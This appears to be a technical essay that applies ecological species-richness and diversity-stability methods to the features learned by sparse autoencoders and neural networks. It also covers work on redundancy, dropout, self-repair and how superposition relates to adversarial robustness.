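The choice of what to count as an observation matters more than the choice of model. Suppose a researcher has 100 documents, and 500 latents each fire five times in one document and never in the others. If the researcher counts firings, these latents are not singletons, and if there are no other singletons, the estimated coverage is 100% and Chao1 adds no unseen latents. If the researcher counts documents, all 500 are singletons, so the next document should contain about 500/100 = 5 new latents.

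The second answer is more believable, because the five firings in one document are really one discovery. Chao2 is the version of Chao1 for such data. With m documents, Q₁ latents found in exactly one of them and Q₂ found in exactly two, it adds

((m − 1)/m) × Q₁²/(2Q₂)

unseen latents. If Q₂ is 250 here, it adds 495. Like Chao1, it is a lower bound.

Even when we count by documents, the Bernoulli product model still assumes that features appear independently of each other within an observation, but latents for "court" and "judge" obviously tend to fire in the same documents. Eriksson drops this assumption and treats each observation as a set, like a day's catch of butterflies or a pack of trading cards. The Good-Toulmin estimate still works, but the bound on its typical error grows in proportion to the size of the largest set. A document can activate thousands of latents, so the bound may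 be too loose to be very useful. Nobody yet has a satisfactory way to calculate the estimate's margin of error when the dependence is strong.

Whatever unit is chosen, Ayed and colleagues prove that no estimator of the missing mass is reliable in relative terms without assumptions about the probabilities pⱼ. For any estimator, there is some set of probabilities for which the ratio of the estimate to the truth does not converge to 1 as the sample grows. They also show that an existing estimator is reliable in this sense when the probabilities have a heavy, roughly power-law tail.

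### What nine SAEs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, provide the data for a survey across training runs. They trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, then used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents one-to-one so that average similarity was highest. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

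By this test, two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared only 30% of them. Two SAEs for a layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42%. When the researchers extended the Pythia comparison to nine SAEs, on average about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

This 35% is the quantity that the Good-Turing estimate uses. The nine dictionaries contain 9 × 32,768 = 294,912 latents, and about 103,000 of them occur in only one run. The estimated coverage is therefore about 65%, and a tenth SAE should have around 11,000 latents that none of the first nine contain.

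With a little more arithmetic, the figures also give a rough estimate of richness:

1. If 42% is typical of all the pairs, an average latent has a match in 42% of the eight other SAEs, or about 3.4 of them.
2. Since 35% of the latents have no match, the remaining 65% must have matches in about 5.2 other SAEs on average.
3. The 192,000 shared latents then form between 31,000 and 51,000 distinct groups, depending on how the matches are distributed.
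4. Adding the 103,000 single-run latents gives between 134,000 and 155,000 distinct latents, more than four times the size of one dictionary.

Chao2 needs the number of latents found in exactly two SAEs, which is at most about 39,000 given these figures. It would therefore add at least 122,000 unseen latents, for a total of at least about 277,000. This estimate is very fragile because singletons make up between two thirds and three quarters of the distinct latents. It also assumes that two latents that match the same third latent always match each other, which was not true of "blue" and "square".

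Many single-run latents are still meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent and scored how well the explanation predicted where the latent fires. One single-run latent, which fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of 1, yet its cosine with its partner in the other SAE was 0.10. Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but anyone who relies on one SAE, for example to build a monitor that reads its latents, will miss some interpretable latents.

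As Paulo and Belrose added SAEs, the share of latents found in only one run fell, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed list of features. In an ordinary ecological community, the share of individuals that belong to new species eventually approaches zero, because every species has some fixed chance of being sampled. Nine runs are too few to establish where the curve ends, but we would expect new latents to keep appearing if some of them came from a continuum of directions and each run learned different ones.

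### Unstable latents in reproducible subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on a middle layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they calculated a reappearance rate, the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

The average rate was about 75%, but few latents were close to it. In the paper's comparison of SAE types, 52% of the latents in this setting were stable (a rate of at least 95%) and 10% were unstable (at most 5%). A separate table comparing layers gives 45% and 8% for the same setting.

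The directions of individual unstable latents change from run to run, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace these latents span in one SAE is a good approximation to the subspace they span in another, so they are not simply noise.

For example, one SAE might learn three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another might learn (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). These are also at right angles to one another and span the same space, but none has a cosine above 0.67 with any of the axes. A survey with a cut-off of 0.7 would therefore count six species, none shared by the two SAEs.

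Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data. Eighty of the true features pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and twenty lay in one shared plane. SAEs recovered the eighty almost every time, while the latents for the other twenty had a reappearance rate of about 0.25. This shows that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, though the researchers acknowledge that some unstable latents in real models may have other causes.

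The subspaces in GPT-2 are also much larger than a plane. The unstable directions had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 in a layer of width 768, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable directions. Such large subspaces make richness harder to estimate. By a standard packing argument, 450 dimensions can hold more than 10⁶⁰ directions with pairwise cosines below 0.7. If each run's directions can fall anywhere in a space this large, no practical survey will run out of new latents.

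### The effect on pooled counts

Ecologists draw an accumulation curve by graphing the number of species found against the number of plots surveyed. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a procedure that could produce such a curve for latents. They go through the SAEs in order and add a latent to a common pool only if its cosine similarity with every latent already there is below 0.7.

Their percentages show roughly what such a pool would contain. The 96 dictionaries have about 1.57 million latents, of which some 154,000 are unstable. An unstable latent reappears in at most four other dictionaries, so these form at least 31,000 distinct groups. The stable latents, 52% of the total, form at most about 9,000 groups, because each appears in nearly every dictionary. Unstable groups would therefore outnumber stable ones in the pool by more than three to one, even though unstable latents make up only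 a tenth of any one dictionary.

If most of the pooled latents are alternative descriptions of the same subspace, the pooled count reflects the number of runs more than the layer. The same caution applies to Chao2's estimate of 277,000 latents for Pythia. This is a lower bound on the number of distinct *latents* that such SAEs could produce, not on the number of features.

Measures that give less weight to rare latents should be less affected by missed latents. In GPT-2, an unstable latent fires on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for a stable one. So only about 3 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are unstable. The pool could grow by thousands of unstable latents without much change in the Hill number of order 2 calculated from firings.

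Unstable latents also contribute less to the SAE's reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for their lower activity, and reconstruction still worsened much less than when they deleted the stable ones. Unstable latents more often responded to spelling, such as words containing "cran", while stable ones more often responded to phrases, such as "no longer", or grammatical roles. These differences are a good reason to report stable and unstable latents separately, but not to discard the unstable ones. When the researchers built a new SAE from the most reproducible latents and trained it briefly, some of its latents shifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

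As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost all the stable latents disappeared, so stability reflects something the network learned. The language model's explanations distinguished the trained network from the random one less well, since latents from the random network could still get high scores.

### The type of SAE

More training doesn't remove the instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The type of SAE makes a much larger difference:

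| SAE type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Keeps the largest activations | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Keeps the largest activations | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Keeps the largest activations | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| Learned threshold for each latent | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

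A latent found in only one run is unstable by definition, so the coverage of a survey of 96 SAEs is at least 100% minus the unstable share. For the plain type, coverage would be at least 99.7%. Such high coverage means only that another SAE *of the same type* would add little. The survey could still miss features, since these SAEs reconstruct the activations less well and may agree partly because they all leave out the same things.

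The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries. In the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, increasing the size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowered the unstable share from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M. A coverage estimate from one dictionary size should not be applied to another.

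All of these SAEs were also trained on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues did the same, and note that this probably makes latents easier to match. Coverage would probably be lower if the runs also differed in their data.

### Predicting which latents reappear

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tested whether they could predict from a single run which of its latents would reappear. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of two other SAEs, and unstable if it had a match in neither. They trained a simple classifier on six measurements from one SAE. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time.

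How often a latent fires was a poor predictor of how rare it is across runs. On its own, firing frequency gave the right ranking only 61% of the time, and for GPT-2 small it did no better than chance. This confirms that rarity in text and rarity across runs are largely separate properties. The best single predictor was how closely a latent is crowded by its nearest neighbours, which gave the right ranking 82% of the time.

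Crowded latents reappear more often, which seems to conflict with the idea of shared subspaces, because one might expect an SAE to have the most freedom to choose its directions in a crowded region. The matches could be coincidental, since a crowded latent is bound to have some latent in the other SAE close by. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when the matched latents fire. The median correlation was 0.95 for the most crowded tenth of stable latents and 0.87 for the most isolated tenth, so the crowded matches are, if anything, more genuine.

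This is strong evidence that stable latents are the same from run to run. It is weaker evidence about the unstable ones, which have no match to compare their firing with. Both findings could be true if crowded latents recur reliably and the unstable ones elsewhere are arbitrary choices within a shared space. Most of the evidence on crowding comes from only three SAEs per setting, although a check with five gave a similar result.

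For a survey, the classifier could flag single-run latents that probably won't recur, without requiring many more runs. It would not find latents missing from the sample.

### Estimates for language model outputs

Researchers have applied these methods more directly to what language models write. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many mathematical theorems a model can name. They asked each of several models 30,000 times for twenty theorems, and counted the distinct theorems they could verify on Wikipedia or two mathematical reference sites. ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 and ChatGPT-4o named 702. Adding an estimate of the unseen theorems reversed the order, with totals of 1,064 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 1,189 for ChatGPT-4o.

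These totals are estimates for a hundred times as many further queries, calculated with a damped version of the Good-Toulmin formula. When Li and colleagues checked the method on held-out answers, it accurately predicted the number of new theorems, but they could test it only up to three times the original sample. The reversal depends on the much longer extrapolation, so it is less certain than the counts.

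Wright and colleagues compared language models at equal coverage instead of extrapolating. They collected 1.7 million responses from 27 models on 155 topics and split them into 70 million claims, and a second model grouped claims with the same meaning. They then reduced every sample to the lowest coverage among the models and calculated the Hill number of order 1. In most model families, newer versions made more diverse claims than older ones. All the models were less diverse than the pages a web search returned.

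The sampling assumptions are easier to meet for theorems than for SAE latents. A researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times and get independent answers. Sampling latents is harder because tokens from the same document are related and each additional SAE has to be trained. Theorems also have names and reference pages, so a researcher seldom needs a cosine cut-off to decide whether two answers are the same, whereas matching latents usually requires one.

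The twenty theorems in one answer are still not independent, because a model that has just listed one is unlikely to repeat it. Claims are also harder to identify than theorems. In a check by Wright and colleagues, about 14% of the claims left out of a group probably belonged in it, and such mistakes create false singletons.

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used Chao1 for a problem closer to that of SAEs. They searched for short pieces of instruction that improve a model's performance on a task, and estimated how many they had not yet found. The pieces came from web searches, a language model's suggestions and an automatic prompt optimizer, each of which supplied them in a batch, so the draws were not fully independent. They therefore present the result as an estimate of what these methods have yet to find. An estimate of unseen latents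 also depends on the type of SAE used.

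## Whether redundancy protects against damage and new data

A better count of features would be useful in practice if networks with more features lost less performance when damaged or given new data. Ecologists have debated for more than half a century whether communities with more species are more stable. They have proposed several ways diversity could stabilize a community, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold for a trained network.

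### The insurance hypothesis

According to the insurance hypothesis, a community with many species is more likely to contain some that do well when conditions harm the others. Suppose one grass yields 10 units in wet years and 2 in dry years, another does the reverse, and wet and dry years alternate. Either grass alone averages 6 units a year. If the better-suited grass takes over the field each year, the field yields 10 units every year, which raises the average and removes the variation between years.

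A third grass that responded to rain exactly like the first would add nothing. In their 1999 model of the hypothesis, Yachi and Loreau found that average output levels off with fewer species when the species' responses vary more. Species added beyond that point are redundant.

### Averaging

Even if no species takes over from another, a total made of many fluctuating parts tends to be steadier than its parts. Suppose there are n parts, each with variance s², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average contains n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs², all divided by n²:

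(ns² + n(n − 1)rs²)/n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

With ten parts, the variance falls to 0.1s² if r = 0 but only to 0.55s² if r = 0.5. The standard deviation is therefore 32% of s in the first case and 74% in the second. Adding more parts hardly helps when r = 0.5, because the variance can't fall below 0.5s².

This formula is closely related to the diversity indices. If the parts have unequal shares and each fluctuates in proportion to its share, the variance of the total is s² divided by the Leinster-Cobbold index of order 2, with correlations as the similarities. Ten equal parts with r = 0.5 are as steady as 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8 independent ones. If the parts are independent, the index is the Hill number of order 2. That number was 1.21 for the dominated forest, so its ten species, if independent, would make it only slightly steadier than a single species.

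Doak, Bigger and colleagues (1998), in *The statistical inevitability of stability-diversity relationships in community ecology*, concluded that averaging will nearly always make community totals steadier as diversity rises, even without strong interactions between species. They recommend treating this averaging effect as a baseline, so a researcher who wants to show that species also help one another has to find more stability than averaging alone would produce.

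### Ten years of prairie plots

Tilman, Reich and Knops ran the main field test, reported in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment* (2006). They sowed 168 plots in Minnesota with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 perennial species, picked at random from a set of 18, and weeded out everything else. Every August for ten years, they clipped, dried and weighed strips of the vegetation. Growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold during the experiment. They defined a plot's stability as its mean biomass divided by its standard deviation over time, after removing any long-term trend.

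The plots with 16 species were about 70% more stable than those with one. Stability also rose with the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the plants' shares, the same index as F. But individual species were less stable in the more diverse plots.

Averaging explains part of the result. Tilman and colleagues found that the variance of a species' biomass rose with the 1.6th power of its mean. If the exponent were 1, dividing a fixed biomass among more species would leave the summed variance unchanged. With an exponent of 1.6, dividing it equally among 16 independent species cuts the variance to 16^(−0.6), or 19%, of its single-species value, which would make a plot about 2.3 times as stable. The real plots gained less stability than this, as expected when some species dominate and all share the same weather. Plots with 16 species also had 180% more biomass than those with one, which raised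 the mean relative to the fluctuations.

Tilman and colleagues found no sign that species offset one another's fluctuations more in diverse plots, as the two grasses do in the example. But Wagg, Roscher and colleagues (2022), in *Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment*, followed a German experiment for 17 years and found that species fluctuating out of step did contribute to stability. The stabilising effect of species richness grew over time, though it seemed to taper off after the first decade.

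Diversity did not protect against every disturbance. In an earlier experiment that Tilman and colleagues discuss, researchers imposed an eight-week drought, and diverse plots lost the same proportion of their biomass as less diverse ones.

### One strong species

A diverse plot might do well only because it is more likely to contain one exceptional species. When researchers pick species at random from a set of 18, each species has a 6% chance of being in a single-species plot and an 89% chance of being in a 16-species plot. Huston (1997), in *Hidden treatments in ecological experiments*, calls this a hidden treatment because changing the number of species also changes the odds of including a dominant one. Huston re-evaluated several earlier experiments and concluded that hidden treatments, not diversity itself, had caused the gains in productivity and stability.

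Ecologists later found a way to separate the two explanations, at least for productivity, by comparing each species' yield in a mixture with its yield when grown alone. They call the gain a selection effect if it comes from productive species taking over, and complementarity if species on average do better together than alone. In a set of European grassland experiments, the selection effect averaged zero and complementarity was positive overall. Wagg and colleagues found that complementarity rose with richness while the selection effect fell. Huston's objection therefore doesn't explain away the grassland results, but it remains a good objection to any experiment that hasn't made this comparison.

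### Large random systems

In 1972 the theorist Robert May concluded that adding species tends to make a randomly connected community unstable, which seems to contradict the field results. In May's model, each of n species, living alone, would return to its usual level after a small disturbance. May then added random interactions. Each species affects any other with probability C, and the effects have a typical strength of α and are equally likely to be positive or negative. When n is large, the community is almost certainly stable if α√(nC) is below 1 and almost certainly unstable if it is above 1. With C = 0.1 and α = 0.2, α√(nC) rises from 0.63 for 100 species to 1.26 for 400, which crosses the threshold into instability.

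Real communities have a non-random structure, which affects their stability. In one set of 12-species models with 15% of the possible interactions, practically none were stable. When the same number of interactions linked species only within three separate groups of four, 35% were stable. Models based on real food webs, with plausible interaction strengths, were also generally more stable than random ones.

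May's result is also compatible with the Minnesota experiment because they concern different kinds of stability. May asked whether every population would return to its former level, while Tilman and colleagues mainly asked whether total biomass would stay steady. In a diverse prairie, total biomass can stay steady even as the populations of individual species fluctuate.

### Which premises a trained network meets

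Averaging requires only a sum of parts whose errors are partly independent. Many quantities in a network are sums of this kind, since a later layer usually adds up contributions from many features. So averaging could in principle work in a network.

The insurance hypothesis is harder to apply to neural networks. When a grass dies in a drought, its neighbours can grow into the space, because they compete for the same light and water. Features do not compete or reproduce in this way, and the weights are fixed once training has ended. A surviving feature can take over a lost feature's role only if the network already contains a mechanism for it, as when the backup latent B became active after A was deleted.

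Training also optimised all the features together, on the same data and for the same objective. Later layers may therefore depend on an exact combination of features, and many features may rely on the same clue in the input. Each grass in the Minnesota plots could also grow alone, so ecologists can compare mixtures with single-species plots. That comparison has no obvious equivalent for a single feature taken out of its network.

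May's model doesn't apply directly either, because in an ordinary pass through a network the signal moves from the first layer to the last and has no equilibrium to return to. The arithmetic is similar to that of interference, though, since in both cases many small random effects add up in proportion to the square root of their number. This is a reason to expect trouble when too many of a network's features are active at once, rather than when it has too many in total.

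The most important quantity in the averaging formula is the correlation r, which in a network depends on the disturbance. Deleting neurons at random damages each one independently, so r is 0 and copies of a feature protect it well. But if the data change so that a clue becomes misleading, all copies of a feature based on that clue fail together, so r is close to 1 and a hundred copies are hardly any better than one.

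### Random subsets of neurons

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues provided the best-known evidence of redundancy in a single layer in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023). They took image classifiers trained on the large ImageNet collection, kept a random subset of the neurons in the last layer before the output, and trained a new linear classifier on those neurons' activations for a different task. With 20% of the 2,048 neurons in that layer of ResNet50, a standard network, accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, was within 5% of that with the whole layer.

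Nanda and colleagues measured redundancy as the share of neurons they could discard while keeping at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy. The results varied a lot with the task:

| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

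Different random subsets of the same size did about equally well, so the useful information is spread through the layer. The researchers call this diffused redundancy. It depends on the layer being wide enough. The redundancy decreased in versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers, and when the final layer had only eight neurons, the classifier needed nearly all of them.

A random subset with more than about 20% of the neurons also did about as well as the same number of leading principal components. This suggests that the layer's useful variation occupies far fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. So the layer is redundant partly because it is not very diverse, at least when diversity means the number of dimensions in use.

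Overall accuracy can also hide damage to particular classes. In every network Nanda and colleagues examined, a few classes lost much more accuracy than the others as neurons were discarded. Similarly, the totals in the prairie plots were steadier than the individual species.

This experiment is weak evidence that networks keep working after damage, because the researchers trained a new classifier after each removal. Suppose ten neurons all have the value 1 when a property is present. The output multiplies each value by 0.1, adds the results and classifies the property as present if the total exceeds 0.5. Deleting six neurons lowers the total to 0.4, so the output is wrong. A retrained output could multiply each of the remaining four values by 0.25 and be right again. Nanda and colleagues showed that the remaining neurons still carry the information, but a network damaged while in use has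 to work with its old weights.

### Dropout and the feature count

Dropout is a training method that seems designed to produce redundancy. At each training step it sets a random share of a layer's neurons to zero, so the network does badly if it depends on any single neuron. In 2024, Marshall and Kirchner reported that networks respond by spreading features over several neurons. A year later, Bereska and colleagues found that dropout lowered measured superposition, though this spreading might be expected to raise it.

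They trained small networks on the three parity tasks described earlier, with 16 to 128 hidden neurons and dropout rates from 0 to 90%. As the dropout rate rose, F fell steadily, by up to 50%. The decline was sharp in narrow networks and milder in wide ones.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that when a feature has to be copied across several neurons to survive, the layer has room for fewer features and the network loses the less essential ones. F doesn't count the copies separately, because a feature spread over three neurons is still one direction and an ideal SAE gives it one latent. For the same reason, the ratio of plain to similarity-sensitive diversity would not detect this redundancy.

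Two hypothetical layers of 12 neurons each illustrate what this means for robustness. One has 12 features, each represented by one neuron, and the other has four features, each represented by three neurons. All the features are equally active, and a feature can still be read if at least one of its neurons survives.

| | 12 features, no copies | 4 features, 3 copies each |
|---|---|---|
| Effective features, F | 12 | 4 |
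| *Each neuron has a 50% chance of deletion* | | |
| Chance that a given feature survives | 50% | 87.5% |
| Chance that four particular features all survive | 6% | 59% |
| *Each feature has a 50% chance of failing on new data* | | |
| Chance that at least one feature still works | 99.98% | 94% |

The layer with the lower F is much safer against deletion if the task needs four particular features, but the layer with the higher F is safer against a change of data if any one feature is enough. Whether more diversity means more robustness therefore depends on the disturbance and on what the network has to preserve.

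The correlation between F and resistance to deletion also depends on why the networks differ. If they have the same width but different dropout rates, F could fall while resistance to deletion rises. If they differ in width, both could rise, since wider layers have room for more features and more copies. A study whose networks differed in both ways could find a positive correlation, a negative one or none.

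Copies are a plausible explanation for the fall in F, but the experiment does not establish it. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so F may have fallen partly because the networks learned less of the tasks. Dropout may also change the size of the activations, which can skew F when the sparsity penalty is fixed. A better test would compare networks with equal accuracy, rescale their activations, and delete neurons without retraining.

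Nanda and colleagues had already trained versions of ResNet50 with dropout rates from 10% to 80% and found almost no effect on diffused redundancy. Penalizing correlated neurons also had almost no effect. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for small networks, because a layer of 2,048 neurons may have had plenty of redundancy to begin with. Bereska and colleagues also found weaker effects in wider networks.

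More recently, Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, argue on theoretical grounds that networks generalise best at an intermediate level of redundancy. They report such a peak in masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of their input. One of their measures is 1 minus the effective rank divided by the layer's width. For the layer with four features and three copies of each, this gives 1 − 4/12 ≈ 0.67. A layer with four equally active neurons and eight that never fire gets the same value but has no protection against deletion, so a measure of unused dimensions can't determine whether a network has backups.

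### Self-repair in language models

Deleting part of a network and running the rest unchanged is a stricter test than retraining a classifier. By 2023, interpretability researchers had done this with language models and found an effect they call self-repair, or the Hydra effect. When they deleted an attention component, later parts of the model changed their output and made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

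Self-repair resembles the insurance hypothesis more closely than copying does, because it occurs in response to a loss. But the compensation is usually partial, and some of it may not come from backups. Many language models rescale their final activation vector to a standard length before predicting the next token, and this alone can hide part of the damage.

For example, suppose the final vector is (3, 3, 4), and its first coordinate sets the model's preference for the correct token. When the model rescales the vector to length 1, that coordinate becomes 0.51. If one attention part contributed (1, 3, 0) and a researcher deletes it, the vector becomes (2, 0, 4). With the original scaling factor, the first coordinate would now be 0.34. But the new vector is shorter, so the model scales it down less, and the coordinate becomes 0.45. Rescaling has therefore recovered about 60% of the loss, although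 no other part of the model has changed its output.

A researcher who measures self-repair to estimate functional redundancy should therefore hold the scale fixed, or at least calculate its contribution separately. Otherwise a component with no backup could seem to have a fairly good one.

### Ensembles and new data

Copies of a feature are of little use when the data change, so the network needs a different feature that still works. Ordinary training may not provide one. Suppose a classifier must distinguish gulls from crows, and nearly all the gulls in its training photographs are in front of the sea. The classifier could label most of the photographs correctly with a feature that detects blue backgrounds, which would leave little error for training to reduce by learning the shape of the bird. It would then fail on photographs of gulls at a rubbish dump.

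Networks seem to rely more on simple features than on complex ones. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet50 and measured how early in the network each one became readable. The simple features often detected colours, such as those of grass or sky, while the complex ones included detectors of object parts such as ears. The complex features tended to have less influence on the network's decisions. A high feature count therefore does not guarantee robustness, because a network can represent many features and still rely mostly on a few simple ones.

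One way to get more varied features is to train several networks from different random starting points and join their features. Zhang and Bottou (2023) found that such an ensemble did better on shifted data than a single large network. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, confirmed this for image classification. The single network had more parameters than the ensemble, but the ensemble still did much better when Yunis trained a linear classifier on the features for shifted data.

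The obvious next step is to make the networks differ on purpose, and here the results are mixed. Yunis tried several methods:

- A method that constrains the training steps of each new network did not improve on random starting points for image classification.
- A method based on CKA, a score for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, did substantially better than random starting points for images. For language modelling, no version of it did.
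- Three other methods for language models made no significant difference. They rewarded networks for making different predictions, or gave extra weight to tokens that the earlier networks had predicted wrongly or with high confidence.

So more diversity than random training provides sometimes helps, but not always, probably because networks can differ in ways that don't matter for the new data. For example, forcing a second gull classifier to differ from the first might make it learn either the bird's shape or the lighting.

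The evidence for images has the same limitation as the work on random subsets of neurons, because the researcher trained a new classifier on the joined features. Suppose three of five networks rely on the background and two on the bird's shape. A classifier trained on some photographs from the rubbish dump can learn to use the two that rely on shape, whereas a majority vote would follow the other three and be wrong.

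Huston's objection applies to ensembles too. If each training run has a 20% chance of learning the shape of the bird, five runs have a 67% chance of including at least one network that does. The ensemble would then do better on average because it is more likely to contain one strong member, just as a plot of 16 species is more likely to contain one strong grass. Researchers could check this by comparing each ensemble with its own best member on the new data. If the two do equally well, the diversity of the ensemble's features explains little of its robustness, and an index of that diversity would predict robustness poorly.

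## Feature counts and resistance to adversarial inputs

Most of the damage considered so far was accidental, such as the random loss of neurons or a change in the photographs, but an attacker designs an adversarial input to do as much harm as possible. Typically, the attacker changes a picture's pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, and a classifier that was right about the original gets the altered version wrong. Averaging gives much less protection against this, because a hundred small errors with random signs typically add up to about ten times one error, while an attacker who controls the signs can make them add up to a hundred times.

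### How overlap could help an attacker

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition may contribute to vulnerability to adversarial inputs. Interference makes the readout of one feature depend slightly on the inputs of others, which is usually harmless because few features are active at once. But an attacker can make small changes to many inputs that all push one readout in the same direction.

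To estimate the size of the effect, suppose n feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions. The squared overlaps of one direction with all n directions, including itself, add up to n/m. If we ignore the ReLU, an input change of length η can move the feature's readout by up to η√(n/m), compared with η without superposition.

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is √5, or about 2.2. If η is 0.1, the best attack changes the feature's own input by only 0.045 and each of the other 99 inputs by about 0.009. Together those 99 changes account for 0.18 of the total shift of 0.22.

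This argument also predicts that adversarial training should lower n/m, the number of features per dimension. In adversarial training, researchers attack the training inputs and train the network to answer correctly anyway. Ordinary training tolerates rare interference, but an attack can produce it on any example, however sparse the features are. If m is fixed and the features are evenly spread, the network can reduce the factor √(n/m) only by representing fewer features.

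This derivation assumes that the network can only drop features from a fixed list. A network that could also learn new features that are harder to attack might end up with more features.

### Toy networks and reconstruction error

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea with attacks limited to a tenth of the average length of an input. As superposition formed, the damage from these attacks more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks of 80% of the input's length.

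Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended both experiments, using toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden neurons. They first trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features had formed opposed pairs. They then trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap between different features was about half as large in the robust network as in the ordinary one.

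In the first experiment, varying the sparsity changes the test inputs as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to an attack. In the second, the adversarially trained networks often resisted attacks better than their features per dimension would suggest, so something besides the number of features must matter. Gorton and Lewis suspect it is how the overlaps between features are arranged.

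Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that the drop occurs because adversarial training makes the network abandon features that help predict the right answer but are easy for an attacker to alter. Fewer features would then remain to be packed into the layer. Elimadi reports that the abandoned features had more interference on average than the retained ones, which tended to form opposed pairs.

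For real networks, Gorton and Lewis had to use indirect evidence. They took versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. After rescaling the activations to a common size, they trained SAEs on each version's activations. With 8, 16 or 32 latents active at a time, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

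A small number of latents could also reconstruct a robust network's activations better because those activations vary along fewer dimensions, even if neither network has overlapping features. Reconstruction error can't distinguish a drop in the number of dimensions used from a drop in overlap.

### Effective features in image classifiers

The most extensive experiments on real tasks come from Bereska and colleagues, who measured F, the effective number of features, in networks with and without adversarial training. Most of the networks were small:

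| Networks | Sizes | Images |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of ordinary neurons | 8, 32, 128 or 512 neurons | Handwritten digits (MNIST) |
| One convolutional layer | 8, 16, 32 or 64 filters | Handwritten digits |
| Deeper networks of both kinds | One size each | Handwritten digits and clothing (Fashion-MNIST) |
| ResNet-18 | ¼, ½, 1 or 2 times the standard width | CIFAR-10 |

The experiments varied the task's difficulty by using between two and ten classes. The listed training strengths are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where the strength ε is the largest change the attack may make to a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The error bars in the comparison of tasks come from three random starting points. Each layer had its own SAE, trained with four latents per neuron and a sparsity penalty of 0.1.

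Bereska and colleagues tested three hypotheses:

- Adversarial training always reduces superposition, as the argument about overlap predicts.
- Harder tasks shift its effect from an increase in features towards a reduction.
- Greater network capacity shifts its effect from a reduction towards an increase.

The results contradicted the first hypothesis and supported the other two. F at most doubled on two-class tasks, and it fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks, especially in early layers. The direction of change also depended on width. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons or filters lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons or 64 filters gained features even on ten-class tasks. Bereska and colleagues distinguish an abundance regime, in which networks with spare capacity add defensive features, from a scarcity regime, in which networks without it prune features.

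In the ResNets, F fell by up to half in the early layers, stayed about the same in the middle and rose up to fourfold in the late layers. In the narrowest ResNet, F did not rise in the late layers.

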